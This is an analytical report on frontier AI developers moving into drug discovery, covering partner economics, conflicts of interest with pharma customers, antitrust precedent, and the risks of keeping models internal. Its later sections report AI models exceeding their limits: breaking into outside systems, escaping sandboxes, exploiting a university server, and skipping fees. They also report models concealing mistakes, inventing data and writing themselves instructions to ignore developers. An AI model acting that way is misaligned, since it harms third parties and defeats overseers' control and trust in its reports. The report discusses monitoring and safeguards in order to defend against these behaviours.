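Recursion has earned substantial sums from partners, but far less than the headline figures suggest. When the merger closed, the combined payments received were more than $450 million, a little over 2% of the more than $20 billion possible (Recursion, 2024). By the summer of 2026 the total had passed $500 million, according to MarketBeat's *Recursion Pharmaceuticals Q2 Earnings Call Highlights*. The company planned to spend up to $375 million in 2026, so all its partner payments to date would cover about 16 months at that rate.

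Recursion's most advanced drug, REC-4881, treats familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited disease that fills the gut with polyps and often leads to cancer. Takeda had developed the drug for cancer, and Recursion found the new use when its models suggested that blocking two enzymes, MEK1 and MEK2, could counteract the genetic fault. Recursion (2026) reported that 13 of 15 patients had fewer or smaller polyps after 12 weeks, with a median reduction of 47%. The group was small, but the disease had no approved drug. *Recursion Secures FDA Alignment on Phase 3 Design for AI-Discovered FAP Drug* (Griffith, 2026) reports that Recursion has since agreed a Phase 3 design with the FDA and expects to start the trial in the second half of 2027.

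REC-1245, a cancer drug in Phase 1, is a better test of the tool. Recursion says its platform found the target, designed the molecule and suggested which patients to treat. The team tested only 204 compounds and reached the molecule within 18 months. At the higher doses, tumours shrank substantially in three of 12 patients, although doctors had not yet confirmed one of the three responses. This is encouraging in patients who had already tried other treatments, but most drugs with early results like these fail.

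### Whether the tools produced the drugs

The table compares the companies. The times have different starting points because the companies became drug developers in different ways.

| Company | Original tool | Best-known drug | Source of the drug | Time taken | What the company or its owners received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celera | Gene database | Ibrutinib | Its chemists, after it bought Axys | 8 years from first synthesis to approval | $4.3–6.6 million at the sale, plus rights to milestones and royalties |
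| Incyte | Gene database | Jakafi | Chemists it hired after 2001 | 10 years from new leadership to approval | Company sales of about $2 billion a year by 2019 |
| Millennium | Gene and target research | Velcade | Purchase of LeukoSite | Under 4 years from purchase to approval | $8.8 billion for the company |
| Human Genome Sciences | Gene database | Benlysta | A gene in its own data | 19 years from founding to approval | $3.6 billion for the company |
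| Schrödinger | Design software | Zasocitinib | Joint work with Nimbus | 15 years so far | $147.3 million of the first $4 billion |
| D. E. Shaw Research | Simulation computers | Drug licensed to Lilly | Its own research | About 20 years from founding to licence | $60 million upfront |
| Recursion | Cell images and AI models | REC-4881 | Takeda's molecule, for a new use | 13 years from founding so far | No drug sales yet |
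| Exscientia | AI design software | None approved | Its own design work | 12 years from founding to merger | About 26% of Recursion |

The original tool was clearly important to Benlysta and zasocitinib. It had little to do with Velcade or Jakafi, and probably little to do with ibrutinib, since the chemistry group that made ibrutinib grew out of the Axys purchase. In those three cases, the tool mainly helped by attracting investors, whose money paid for experienced chemists or existing drugs. That strategy can be profitable, but it depends on choosing the right chemists and drugs, and a better tool doesn't necessarily help with that.

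The owners' returns depended heavily on how long they kept the molecule. Celera sold ibrutinib before any human trial and received only a few million dollars upfront for a group of programmes. Nimbus waited for a good Phase 2 result and received $4 billion. Incyte kept Jakafi through to market, at least in the United States. This fits Teece's theory, with the qualification that Nimbus captured a large share of its drug's value despite having few staff or laboratories of its own and no sales force. A patented molecule with good evidence from patients was enough, because several large companies could supply the missing assets and would compete to buy it.

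All these comparisons suffer from survivorship bias. People remember ibrutinib because it succeeded, and keeping a drug looks wise only when the drug works. Many other toolmakers achieved much less. deCODE Genetics, an Icelandic company that searched for disease genes and tried to develop drugs based on them, went bankrupt in 2009. Sequenom, which the Los Angeles Times listed alongside Celera and Incyte as a would-be seller of genetic data, ended up selling diagnostic tests. A complete list of genomics companies from 2000 would almost certainly show a lower success rate than the table.

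A single approved drug is also weak evidence of how good a company's tool is. At the average success rate of 12.5% from Phase 1, a company that takes five unrelated candidates into trials has about a 49% chance of getting at least one of them approved. With ten candidates, the chance is about 74%. Any company with enough money to keep trying will probably succeed eventually, whether or not its tool is better than others.

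The table also has some bias in the other direction, because it counts only drugs that the toolmakers owned. Customers may have used Incyte's database or Schrödinger's software to find many other medicines. Those medicines would show that the tools were useful to science, but also that their owners let most of the profit go to other companies.

### How frontier developers differ

The most obvious difference is capital. Anthropic has roughly $132 billion in cash and investments, more than 200 times what Celera had in 2006. Schrödinger had $373 million in September 2026. But a lack of money does not explain Celera's mistake, since a richer company with the same doubts about ibrutinib might have sold it just as cheaply.

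A gene database also differs from a general-purpose model in that it helps mainly with choosing targets, whereas Claude or GPT-Rosalind can assist with many stages of drug development. Such a model could make some complementary assets cheaper, so that a small team like Mithril's would need fewer specialists. But if the developer sells the same model to drug companies, they get the savings too, and they start with far more experience. Like Celera, which faced improving public gene data, AI developers face free or cheap alternatives that keep improving.

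The third difference is income from other work. Celera and Incyte turned to drugs because their main businesses were failing. Anthropic's main business is growing quickly, so it could fund a slow drug programme for years. It could also easily abandon the programme, since even a successful drug would barely affect the company's results. Incyte would have had to find another business if its drugs had failed. Isomorphic Labs, which is building its own clinical operation, is closer to Incyte's position.

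Like the earlier toolmakers, frontier developers are buying companies to get drug programmes and expertise. Anthropic acquired its first drug programmes with Mithril and much of its expertise with Coefficient Bio, much as Celera bought Axys and Millennium bought LeukoSite. Mithril used Claude from the start, so its antibodies are more closely connected to Anthropic's tool than Velcade was to Millennium's. If one of these antibodies reaches patients, people will still reasonably ask how much credit belongs to Claude and how much to Mithril's founder and advisers.

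### Results that would show a change

The first sign could come within a few years, from the prices that drug companies pay for preclinical drug candidates. If a frontier developer repeatedly sold candidates for much larger upfront payments than ordinary biotechnology companies get, this would show that buyers trusted its models. The evidence would be fairly weak, because buyers can be too enthusiastic.

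A full set of drugs would be better evidence. A developer could publicly list each programme when it starts and record whether the target and the molecule came from its model or from an acquired company. If it took 20 of its own candidates into Phase 1, two or three would win approval at the average success rate. If the diseases were of average difficulty, six or more approvals would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. Some of the successful drugs should also act on targets that no other company was already testing, because earlier tools were least successful with new targets.

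If a developer supplies models and leaves the drugs to others, its share of the proceeds would indicate how much drug companies value those models. Schrödinger got 3.7% of the first payment for zasocitinib, and only because it owned part of Nimbus. If a drug company agreed to pay a model supplier 10% or more of a successful drug's profits, without the supplier investing in the research or trials, that would suggest the company thought it could not easily get the model elsewhere.

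## Selling to drug companies while competing with them

Incyte closed its database business after turning to drugs, so it did not have to keep customers who were also competitors. Anthropic plans to keep selling Claude to drug companies while it develops its own drugs. Those companies have to decide how much of their research to show a supplier that might one day own a competing drug.

### How the conflict arises

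A biotechnology company working on an immune disease might give Claude an unpublished target, the sequences of its best antibodies and the results of failed experiments. Anthropic may hold some of this data for a time. It also sets the price of Claude, decides which version the company can use, and can end the contract. As long as Anthropic only sells Claude, it has good reason to help the company, because a successful customer buys more. If Anthropic starts a programme for the same disease, the customer's success could make Anthropic's own drug less valuable.

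If Anthropic sells to a drug company it competes with, it could learn from the customer's data, give the customer a worse or later model than Anthropic's own scientists use, or cut off access. The customer would notice a loss of access at once. It might also notice a delay, but Anthropic could blame safety checks or a chip shortage, perhaps truthfully. Misuse of data could stay hidden permanently. Patent applications normally stay secret for 18 months, and many companies work independently on the same popular targets, so any resemblance between a developer's programme and a customer's could plausibly be a coincidence.

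A rough calculation shows when Anthropic would profit from cutting off a customer's access to Claude. Suppose a drug company brings Anthropic $10 million a year in profit, and Anthropic owns a competing candidate worth $110 million, like the riskier one in the earlier valuation. Suppose also that the candidate would lose 40% of its value, or $44 million, if the customer's drug succeeded. If losing Claude made the customer 10 percentage points less likely to succeed, Anthropic would gain $4.4 million once and lose $10 million every year. But if Anthropic's drug had done well in Phase 2 and was worth $4 billion, as zasocitinib was, the gain would be $160 million, or 16 years of profit from that customer.

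So the temptation is small while Anthropic's drugs are at an early stage, and would grow if the drugs did well. This calculation doesn't apply to misuse of data, because a developer that secretly learned from a customer's data would lose sales only if somebody found out.

### What happened in AI coding

Software companies have already faced this problem. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) cites Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton, who argued that price competition between models pushes developers to build the same kinds of applications as their customers. Cursor, a popular coding tool, ran largely on Anthropic's models and was one of Anthropic's best customers. In February 2025, Anthropic launched Claude Code, which competes directly with Cursor.

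Cursor survived, and about a year later it, Claude Code and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot together held more than 70% of the market for AI coding tools, in roughly equal shares. A company can therefore survive competition from its supplier, at least when the supplier keeps selling to it.

Anthropic cut off access for Windsurf, another coding tool built on Claude, in 2025 when OpenAI was about to buy it. Anthropic's chief science officer said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". After that deal collapsed, the coding company Cognition bought Windsurf and announced Windsurf had full access to Claude again. Anthropic also cut off OpenAI in August 2025, saying OpenAI had used Claude to test GPT-5 before its launch. In January 2026 Anthropic blocked xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which had been using Claude through Cursor.

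Brookings points out that Anthropic was promoting Claude Code to Windsurf's customers at the time, so it had a second reason to cut Windsurf off. That may have played a part, but all three cases involved a competing model developer, and Cursor kept its access. They are good evidence that Anthropic will refuse to supply rivals in its main business, and weaker evidence about how it would treat a drug company. (Brookings discloses that Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic, are among its donors.)

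Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using its services "to build a competing product or service" without its approval. Read literally, this could include developing a medicine that competes with one of Anthropic's own, though that reading is hard to justify while Anthropic sells no medicines. Google and OpenAI have narrower rules against using their services or outputs to develop competing models.

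A large drug company could lose Claude and still have its medicines, trials and sales force. A company that uses Claude to build its own AI platform for drug discovery is much more exposed, because it already competes with Claude Science. Ellis-Taitt (2026), in *AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers*, thinks these specialist companies have only a short time to show that they offer something the large AI developers cannot build or buy.

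### Drug companies' worries about their data

In the September 2026 Reuters report carried by NDTV, two people familiar with Anthropic's work said customers might worry that Anthropic would learn from their competing drug programmes, even though it walls off their data. The report names no customer that has complained. But The Information's *Why Biotech and Banks Fear Handing Anthropic Their Data*, from December, found that many businesses were wary of trusting the main AI developers. It also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI need more data from industries such as biotechnology to improve their models in those fields. A developer therefore has a reason to want drug companies' data even if it never makes a drug.

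A barrier against misuse must stop Anthropic from training models on customers' work, which its commercial terms in 2025 did not allow, and keep its drug teams from reading customers' prompts and results. It should also cover usage records, because a competitor might learn something from a sudden rise in one customer's use of antibody-design tools, even without opening any files.

A complete barrier is difficult in biology because developers also have to look for people making weapons, so a person or program must examine what scientists ask. Vetting gives developers still more information. OpenAI, for example, asks applicants to explain what they will use GPT-Rosalind for. A developer could keep its safety staff apart from its drug teams, and monitoring within the customer's own storage would also help. Customers also care about this for commercial reasons. thezvi lists problems with data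 retention on Fable, which Anthropic discusses in its share filing, among the reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter.

Restricting access to a partner's files is easier than stopping scientists from using what they remember. After its projects with six drug developers, Anthropic wrote that "we've learned a lot about how Claude can support drug development". Much of that knowledge is general, and the partners presumably wanted Anthropic to use it to improve Claude. But a scientist who has spent months on a partner's antibody also remembers which designs failed. Keeping the scientists who work with partners off Anthropic's own programmes would better protect partners, but it would also reduce what the company learns from doing both kinds of work.

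Michael Pourdehnad of Bristol Myers Squibb said the company's data had stayed protected during its work with Claude, according to Inc. Russia. That is encouraging, but he was speaking as a partner in a joint project, and a customer can't see what its supplier does internally.

OpenAI has less of a conflict because it owns no drug programmes, but it too will hold sensitive information. Orchestra Bio, which it bought in October, sells agents that track the timelines of drug programmes. If a manufacturing batch fails, the agents work out which trial dates will slip, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Buys One-Person Biotech to Prove Claude Can Make Drugs*. That information would be valuable to a competitor, so OpenAI has to keep each customer's data separate.

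### The limits Anthropic has set

Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, told Reuters that "we're not competing with pharma and biotech companies" whose business is bringing drugs to market. He said that Anthropic would work on needs that industry would not address, and that it would not run clinical trials for now, partly because of concerns about competition.

The limit on diseases is vague. CTech reported in the summer that Anthropic would focus "in part" on neglected diseases, which leaves room for others. In the Reuters interview, Kauderer-Abrams also hoped that AI would speed up work on conditions thought "undruggable", meaning too difficult to treat. Drug companies would want to treat many of those conditions if they knew how.

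Rare diseases are not always neglected. Novartis's del-desiran, a drug for one type of muscular dystrophy, was expected to have high sales. Anthropic's first programmes are for other types, so they would not have competed with it for patients, but they are in a field that at least one very large company finds attractive.

"For now" also has a likely end date of late 2028, when Mithril's first candidate could be ready for human trials. If Anthropic runs those trials itself, it will drop one of its two limits, though few customers would object to trials for a disease that has no treatment. If it sells or licenses the candidate instead, it may have to choose one of its customers over the others.

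In its share filing of October 26, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it expects AI to speed up medicine and potentially cure cancer, Alzheimer's and heart disease (quoted in Turner, 2026, *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*). These are some of the drug industry's largest markets. The passage concerns AI in general, including what customers might do with Claude, so it is not a plan to compete with them. Anthropic also told investors that it had begun making biological discoveries directly, and gave the example of a molecular machine that might be useful for gene editing. A discovery like that could be valuable to several of its customers, and Anthropic would decide who could use it.

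Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) adds that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must take account of the people its conduct materially affects. Customers could argue that this includes them, but under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the duty.

Anthropic is itself a customer of companies it competes with. It rents computing power from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which all have their own AI models. Anthropic warns in the filing that such companies could favour their own products in pricing, placement or access to computing capacity, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. A drug company could make a similar complaint about Anthropic.

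### Narasimhan's two roles

Vas Narasimhan, the head of Novartis, sits on Anthropic's board. Anthropic gets advice from someone who knows how to develop drugs, and Novartis gets an early understanding of an important technology. But Anthropic also sells Claude to Novartis's competitors, including Sanofi and AbbVie. If the board discusses what those companies buy or how much they pay, Narasimhan could learn things they would not tell Novartis.

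He also owes Novartis loyalty and knows its unpublished plans. If Anthropic's board considered a programme in a disease that Novartis was about to enter, advising either company freely would risk harming the other. He could leave the room for such discussions, but Anthropic might need his advice most in them.

American law bars a person from serving as a director or senior officer of two competing companies, unless their competing sales are small. The law is unlikely to apply to Narasimhan now, since Anthropic sells no drugs and Novartis sells no AI models, but it could if Anthropic put a drug on the market. Eric Schmidt, who then ran Google, left Apple's board in 2009 as Google moved further into Apple's business. Steve Jobs said Schmidt would have had to miss larger and larger parts of Apple's meetings. Narasimhan could face the same difficulty well before the law required him to give up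 one of his roles.

### Illumina and Grail

The closest antitrust precedent comes from cancer testing. Illumina makes machines that read DNA, and in 2015 it founded Grail to develop a blood test that could detect many types of cancer early. It later sold most of its stake, then agreed in 2020 to buy Grail back in a deal worth about $8 billion. Several other companies developing similar tests relied on Illumina's machines.

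The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two main US antitrust authorities, sued in March 2021. It argued that owning Grail would give Illumina a reason to hold back Grail's rivals, because Illumina would earn much more from selling a Grail test than from selling the supplies for a rival's test. Illumina also had the means, because the rivals had no adequate alternative to its products. It could charge them more, deliver new machines late or give them poor technical support.

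Illumina answered with a standard contract, the Open Offer, which any American company developing cancer tests could sign. The table compares its main promises with those an AI developer might make to drug companies.

| Possible harm | Illumina's promise | Equivalent for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from customers' data | A barrier between Grail and its rivals' confidential information | A barrier between drug teams and customers' prompts, results and usage records |
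| A worse or later product | The same prices and access to new products as Grail | The same models as the developer's own drug teams, at the same time |
| Loss of supply | A contract lasting until August 2033 | Guaranteed access for the length of a drug programme |

The contract also provided for outside audits and binding arbitration. Anthropic's public statements are much looser, although its contracts with individual customers may go further. Illumina could promise to supply a machine for 12 years, but an AI model is out of date within a year or two, so a drug company would need a right to whichever models the developer was using at the time.

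Illumina completed the purchase in August 2021 without waiting for regulators. An administrative judge at the FTC sided with Illumina in 2022, but the commissioners overruled the judge the following spring and ordered Illumina to sell Grail. In December 2023 a federal appeals court found substantial evidence that the deal was likely to harm competition. But it sent the case back to the FTC because the agency had judged the Open Offer by too strict a standard. Illumina had to show only that its promises reduced the harm enough that it was no longer substantial, not that they removed it completely.

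Illumina gave up two days later, so the American case ended without a final decision on whether a supplier's written promises are enough. Illumina made Grail a separate company in June 2024. The European Commission had also blocked the deal and fined Illumina €432 million for completing it early, but the EU's highest court ruled in September 2024 that the commission lacked the power to review it.

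The case supports drug companies' worries because the appeals court accepted that a toolmaker could have both the means and the incentive to harm its customers. But it is a poor match for their situation, because Grail's rivals had only one adequate supplier, while drug companies can choose among several. Illumina was also buying a company, and American merger law lets the government act against a purchase before any harm occurs. Anthropic's purchase of a one-person startup is unlikely to raise the same concern, and Anthropic could build a drug business internally without any merger review. The concern would be more relevant if a frontier developer bought a whole drug company, which Edward Kliphuis of the investment firm Sofinnova expects to happen in 2027, according to Ellis-Taitt.

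### Why US law gives customers little protection

Without a merger, a customer that lost access would probably have to show that the developer had illegally refused to deal with it. That is hard to show, because American companies are generally free to choose their customers. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court ruled that antitrust law did not require a telephone company to give rivals better access to its network, even if it had a monopoly. In *linkLine* (2009), the court ruled that a company with no duty to supply its rivals also has no duty to offer them a price at which they can compete.

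The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985). The owner of three ski areas had sold a joint ticket with a smaller neighbour for years, then ended the arrangement and refused to sell the neighbour tickets even at the full public price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the owner, partly because it seemed to be giving up profit to hurt a competitor. A drug company that had paid for Claude for years could make a similar argument if Anthropic suddenly refused to sell it access.

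But it would first have to show that Anthropic had monopoly power or was likely to get it. Courts usually look for a market share well above half. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, put Anthropic's share of business spending on models at 40% at the end of 2025, with OpenAI at 27% and Google at 21%. Brookings also concludes that current law offers customers little hope.

If a developer misused a drug company's data, the company could sue for breach of contract or theft of trade secrets without showing that the developer was a monopoly. The law is therefore most useful against this kind of harm, although customers are also least likely to discover it.

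### What a non-discrimination rule would change

Brookings supports a proposal from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group, for a rule against unreasonable discrimination between customers in similar situations. Suppose two biotechnology companies apply for access to Mythos and both pass the safety checks, but one is working on a disease that Anthropic has also chosen. Under the rule, Anthropic could not refuse that company, charge it more or make it wait longer for that reason. It could still turn away an applicant that failed the checks.

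Much would depend on whether Anthropic's own drug team counted as a customer. If it did not, Anthropic could treat all drug companies equally while giving its own scientists a better model six months earlier. If it did, outside companies could demand each new model as soon as the drug team started using it. That would make it harder to test models internally before release, which is often a sensible safety precaution. A compromise would be to let safety and research staff use a new model first, but make the drug programmes wait until vetted customers had it too.

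Safety would be the hardest exception to police. In a case like Anthropic's earlier restrictions on Mythos, a regulator would need enough technical knowledge to tell a real safety concern from a pretext. The rule would also not stop a developer from learning from customers' data.

Congress would have to pass a new law. One model is the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a bill from the early 2020s that would have stopped the largest online platforms from unfairly favouring their own products. It never became law, and in March 2026 Brookings thought a new attempt was unlikely to succeed given the political climate.

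### The case for allowing both

One argument for vertical integration is weak for drugs. Economists often say that a single company may charge less than a supplier and a customer that each add a markup. But even if half of the $410,000 estimated earlier for a large design run were profit for the developer, removing it would save only about $205,000 on a product that costs hundreds of millions to develop.

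A much better argument for letting AI developers make drugs is that they might produce extra treatments. If Anthropic develops a drug for a disease that nobody else would have worked on, patients gain and none of its drug-company customers loses a sale. Even in a crowded field, another competitor could give patients a better or cheaper medicine. A rule that kept AI developers out of drugs would protect existing companies but leave some patients worse off. Brookings, writing about software, does not recommend banning developers from their customers' markets.

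Customers can also leave, and several drug companies already use both OpenAI and Anthropic. A company worried about its data can run an open-weight model on its own computers, where no supplier can read the prompts or withdraw the model. That model might be weaker, but the company could use it for its most secret work and Claude for the rest. Large drug companies also have some bargaining power. EMARKETER's *Anthropic targets pharma with Claude Science platform and drug discovery ambitions* points to their own AI tools and decades of private research data, and says partnerships are more likely than Anthropic becoming a drugmaker.

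Switching suppliers becomes harder as customers buy more than the model. A laboratory that has built its daily work around Claude Science would have to rebuild it elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapur expect the problem to be worst with digital workers, which accumulate knowledge from every team in a company. Unless customers can take that knowledge with them, such a worker may be almost impossible to replace.

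Drug companies also have few other leading developers to switch to. One that left Anthropic for Google would be buying from a company whose parent owns Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company. OpenAI is the only one of the three whose corporate group has no drug programme. That could help it win customers from the other two, which gives it a commercial reason not to own drugs.

### Signs that the barriers hold or fail

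An outside audit would be the best evidence of how Anthropic handles customers' data. Auditors could check the access records for customers' files, the rules on training data, and whether anyone moved from a partner's project to a competing Anthropic project. They could publish the result without revealing any customer's research. It would also help if Anthropic filed a dated record of its reasons with the auditors whenever it chose a drug target. If a customer later suspected copying, the auditors could compare that record with what the customer had told Claude and when.

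Outsiders can check some of the rest. If Anthropic's drug teams keep getting stronger biology models months before vetted companies do, customers will have good reason to doubt that safety is the only explanation. Expressly exempting medicines from the ban on competing products would reassure customers, and Anthropic would give up very little by doing it. Cutting off a drug company that was working on the same disease would be a clear failure, even if the contract allowed it.

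The choice of new programmes will matter more than the promise not to compete. Working only on diseases that have no commercial programme would fit what Kauderer-Abrams told Reuters, but developing a drug for a common cancer would not. The earliest warning may come from drug companies, if they keep using Claude for paperwork and trial planning but move their unpublished targets to models they run themselves.

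## Whether keeping research inside a developer makes it safer

Anthropic kept Mythos from almost all outside biologists for part of 2026, citing safety. Any such safety benefit comes from restricting the model rather than from owning the research, so the useful comparison is between a strong biology model that only its developer can use and the same model when vetted scientists can use it too.

### Why fewer users can be safer

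The main argument for internal use is that fewer people can reach the model. Suppose one person in a million would try to use it for a biological attack. Ten million customers would include about ten such people, while a thousand employees would have a 0.1% chance of including one. Fifty thousand vetted scientists would have about a 5% chance, even if the vetting were no better than picking people at random. These numbers are illustrative, and a trained biologist could do more harm than most customers. Still, moving from general release to vetted access probably reduces the risk much more than moving from vetted access to internal use.

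A developer that sells no access also stops rivals from distilling the model through customer accounts. This helps with safety as well as profit, because a copy might lack the original's safeguards.

Supervision is easier inside one company too. The developer can train the users, control the computers and stop a job quickly. OpenAI has built a central system that can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. Internal use can also reveal problems before customers meet them. OpenAI described an internal test of a new model that could work towards a goal for a long time. Earlier models had stopped at the limits of their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, but this one often looked for ways to act outside it. OpenAI says it uses lessons from limited deployment to strengthen its safeguards before giving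 more people access.

Finally, a period of internal use could give defenders time to prepare, but it would usually be short. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) cites an estimate by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, that developers' internal models are on average about two months ahead of public ones. A company that screens DNA orders might update its software in that time, but nobody could develop a vaccine or a drug. Most of the people who would use the head start work at health agencies, DNA suppliers and vaccine makers, so the developer would have to give them access anyway.

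### Staff with fewer safeguards

Developers often remove some protections when they use a model themselves. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions, which developers train to comply with any request and use for research. Employees may also be able to change a model's standing instructions or connect it to other systems, which customers usually cannot do.

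Developers have good reason to let some of their researchers use models without safeguards, because a researcher who wants to know whether a model could help a criminal has to see how it answers without them. But the people with the freest access are then the hardest for outsiders to watch. At a developer with its own wet lab, one employee might have an unrestricted model, biological training and laboratory equipment. A vetted scientist at a university might have all three too, but the developer and the university would each have some chance of noticing misuse.

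Developers have published more about the danger from their models than from their staff. In a risk report, Anthropic (2025) argued that its summer 2025 models posed no significant risk of sabotage, but it excluded cases where human wrongdoing was central. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by staff at Apollo Research, recommends giving each employee only the access their work requires, possibly with security clearances for the strongest systems. Apollo studies whether AI systems deceive their developers.

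Keeping a model internal does little to prevent its theft. To steal a closed model's parameters, a thief has to break into the developer's systems whether or not the developer sells access. A model that nobody can buy may be a more attractive target. Kwon and Casper list defences such as computers with no internet connection, special hardware to protect the parameters, and monitoring for disloyal staff. They expect competition to discourage companies from adopting these defences, because strong security is expensive and slows the work down.

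### What happened inside developers in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the agents got onto the internet, exploited security flaws and reached a limited amount of private data. OpenAI called it the most severe event of this kind that its models had caused. No outside user was involved, so restricting outside access to the model would not have prevented it.

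Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but because of a setup mistake the connection was real. The models still had their safety training, but Anthropic had run them without the classifiers and monitoring that usually guard against misuse of its released models. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on July 23, after searching its own records.

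The company also took a long time to find everything. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed an incident from January, which it found in August. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic published a further report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), on October 9. It covers less serious behaviour on real websites, some run by American government agencies, and describes the effects as minimal. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview hit an error in a university's public analysis tool during a scientific calculation. It found a flaw in the university's server and ran commands on the server to finish the work, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. In another, Mythos 5 obtained data from a state agency without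 paying the usual fee while a company researcher was using it for ordinary work. Anthropic says that in most of the cases Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

OpenAI disclosed in September that while it was training GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to conceal mistakes and invent missing historical data. Fried and Sabin report that another model made up a company's earnings after failing to find them. A laboratory agent that made up a result after a failed measurement could mislead a drug programme for months.

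OpenAI tightened its security in August. It paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it meant to release, isolated risky software more strictly and extended its monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). But on September 20, a model in training got past the network barriers and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

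According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company now trains frontier models with no live internet access and has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape. OpenAI reviews a model's safety before moving it from research to internal deployment, and again before external deployment. Internal deployment matters most for in-house science, because employees can then connect the model to the internet, company code and internal systems. At that stage OpenAI relies less on isolation and more on the model's training and on monitoring, which covers all internal uses where a model has tools.

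OpenAI does not assume that internal use is safe. It wrote in August that as models become more capable, "the risks associated with developing and testing them internally also ..." (quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*).

### What the incidents mean for a laboratory

None of these incidents involved biological materials or laboratory equipment. Several came from tests in which the developer had asked the model to hack something, a very different task from improving an antibody. They therefore give no indication of how often an agent running experiments would break a rule, and they are not evidence that one would try to make anything dangerous.

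The university case is the closest to ordinary research, because Claude was trying to complete a legitimate calculation and went too far. An agent with the same habit could be a problem in a laboratory, where a request may be refused or an instrument locked to protect people. Developers may be training this habit into their models by accident. Anthropic has found training tasks that rewarded models for getting around the limits on their tools, and is removing or fixing them, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

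Slow detection would also matter more. Under the system OpenAI described in August, monitors aim to raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting a possible problem. Staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a serious violation before they are expected to pause the work. That may be quick enough for much computer work, but a laboratory robot can do a lot in an hour, and nobody can undo a physical experiment. The equipment therefore needs its own limits that don't depend on an alert.

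In other ways a laboratory is easier to control than the internet. A robot can use only the materials and tools people give it. Supplies take days to arrive, and someone usually has to load them. A company can disconnect the controlling computer from the internet and restrict the agent to approved materials and operations. With sensible limits, an agent optimising a harmless protein probably poses little danger, even if it sometimes behaves badly on a computer.

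### Safeguards for AI-directed experiments

Human approval works as a safeguard only if people have time to think. The system in the Ginkgo experiment tested more than 36,000 recipes, too many for anyone to review each one carefully. The errors at Mithril also show that people will approve an AI's mistakes. It makes more sense for a person to approve an experiment's limits in advance, including its materials, quantities and equipment, and for simple software to block anything outside them. Changing those limits or using a new kind of organism would need fresh approval.

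A DNA supplier that screens orders compares the requested sequence with known dangerous ones and confirms that the customer is legitimate. This protects against a malicious employee as well as a misbehaving AI agent, because neither controls the supplier. A developer that made its own DNA would lose this outside check and need to replace it.

Before work starts, a biosafety committee reviews what the researchers will handle, what could go wrong, and what containment and training they need. The US National Institutes of Health requires such committees at institutions that take its money for work with engineered DNA, and at least two members must come from outside the institution. A developer that pays for its own research may not be required to have a committee, though many companies set one up voluntarily. Reviewers used to judging a fixed plan would also need to ask how far an AI agent could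 change the plan once the experiment was running.

Access logs record who used a model or a machine, and what they did. The record of an AI agent's work should come from the instruments, not from the agent's own account. OpenAI found 27 work summaries in which one of its unreleased models had written itself instructions to ignore its developers. A developer should store laboratory logs where neither agents nor the scientists using them can edit the entries.

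Developers can block unsafe actions automatically. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also tried its tools for detecting and blocking unsafe web actions on the cases in the October report, and the tools stopped them all. This was a fairly easy test, since the company already knew what it was looking for. A similar system for laboratory equipment would be worth having, but only in addition to physical limits.

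### Rules triggered by release

Safety rules for biology often apply to use, even when nothing is sold. An American laboratory must register with the government to keep any of the most dangerous germs or toxins, and drug companies must show the FDA their plans before they test a drug in people. But AI rules mostly apply when a company releases a model, although some recent laws also cover internal use. The table summarises four sets of rules that Kwon and Casper examined in January 2026.

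| Rule | What release triggers | What internal use triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Detailed reports on the most capable general-purpose models | Probably some duties, including a general safety framework and reports of serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | A public report on the model | A published plan for managing risk, confidential summaries every quarter, and incident reports within 15 days |
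| New York's RAISE Act | A public report on the model | Much the same as California, but with incident reports within 72 hours and registration of large developers |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill in Congress | A ban on release unless the developer complies | A duty to hand over code, data and the model on request, with little means of enforcement |

The European Union's position is the least certain. The AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use", which Pistillo thinks can include internal deployment. The Act can also apply to a developer outside the EU if someone in the EU uses the system's output. But it exempts models and systems that a company builds and uses only for scientific research and development.

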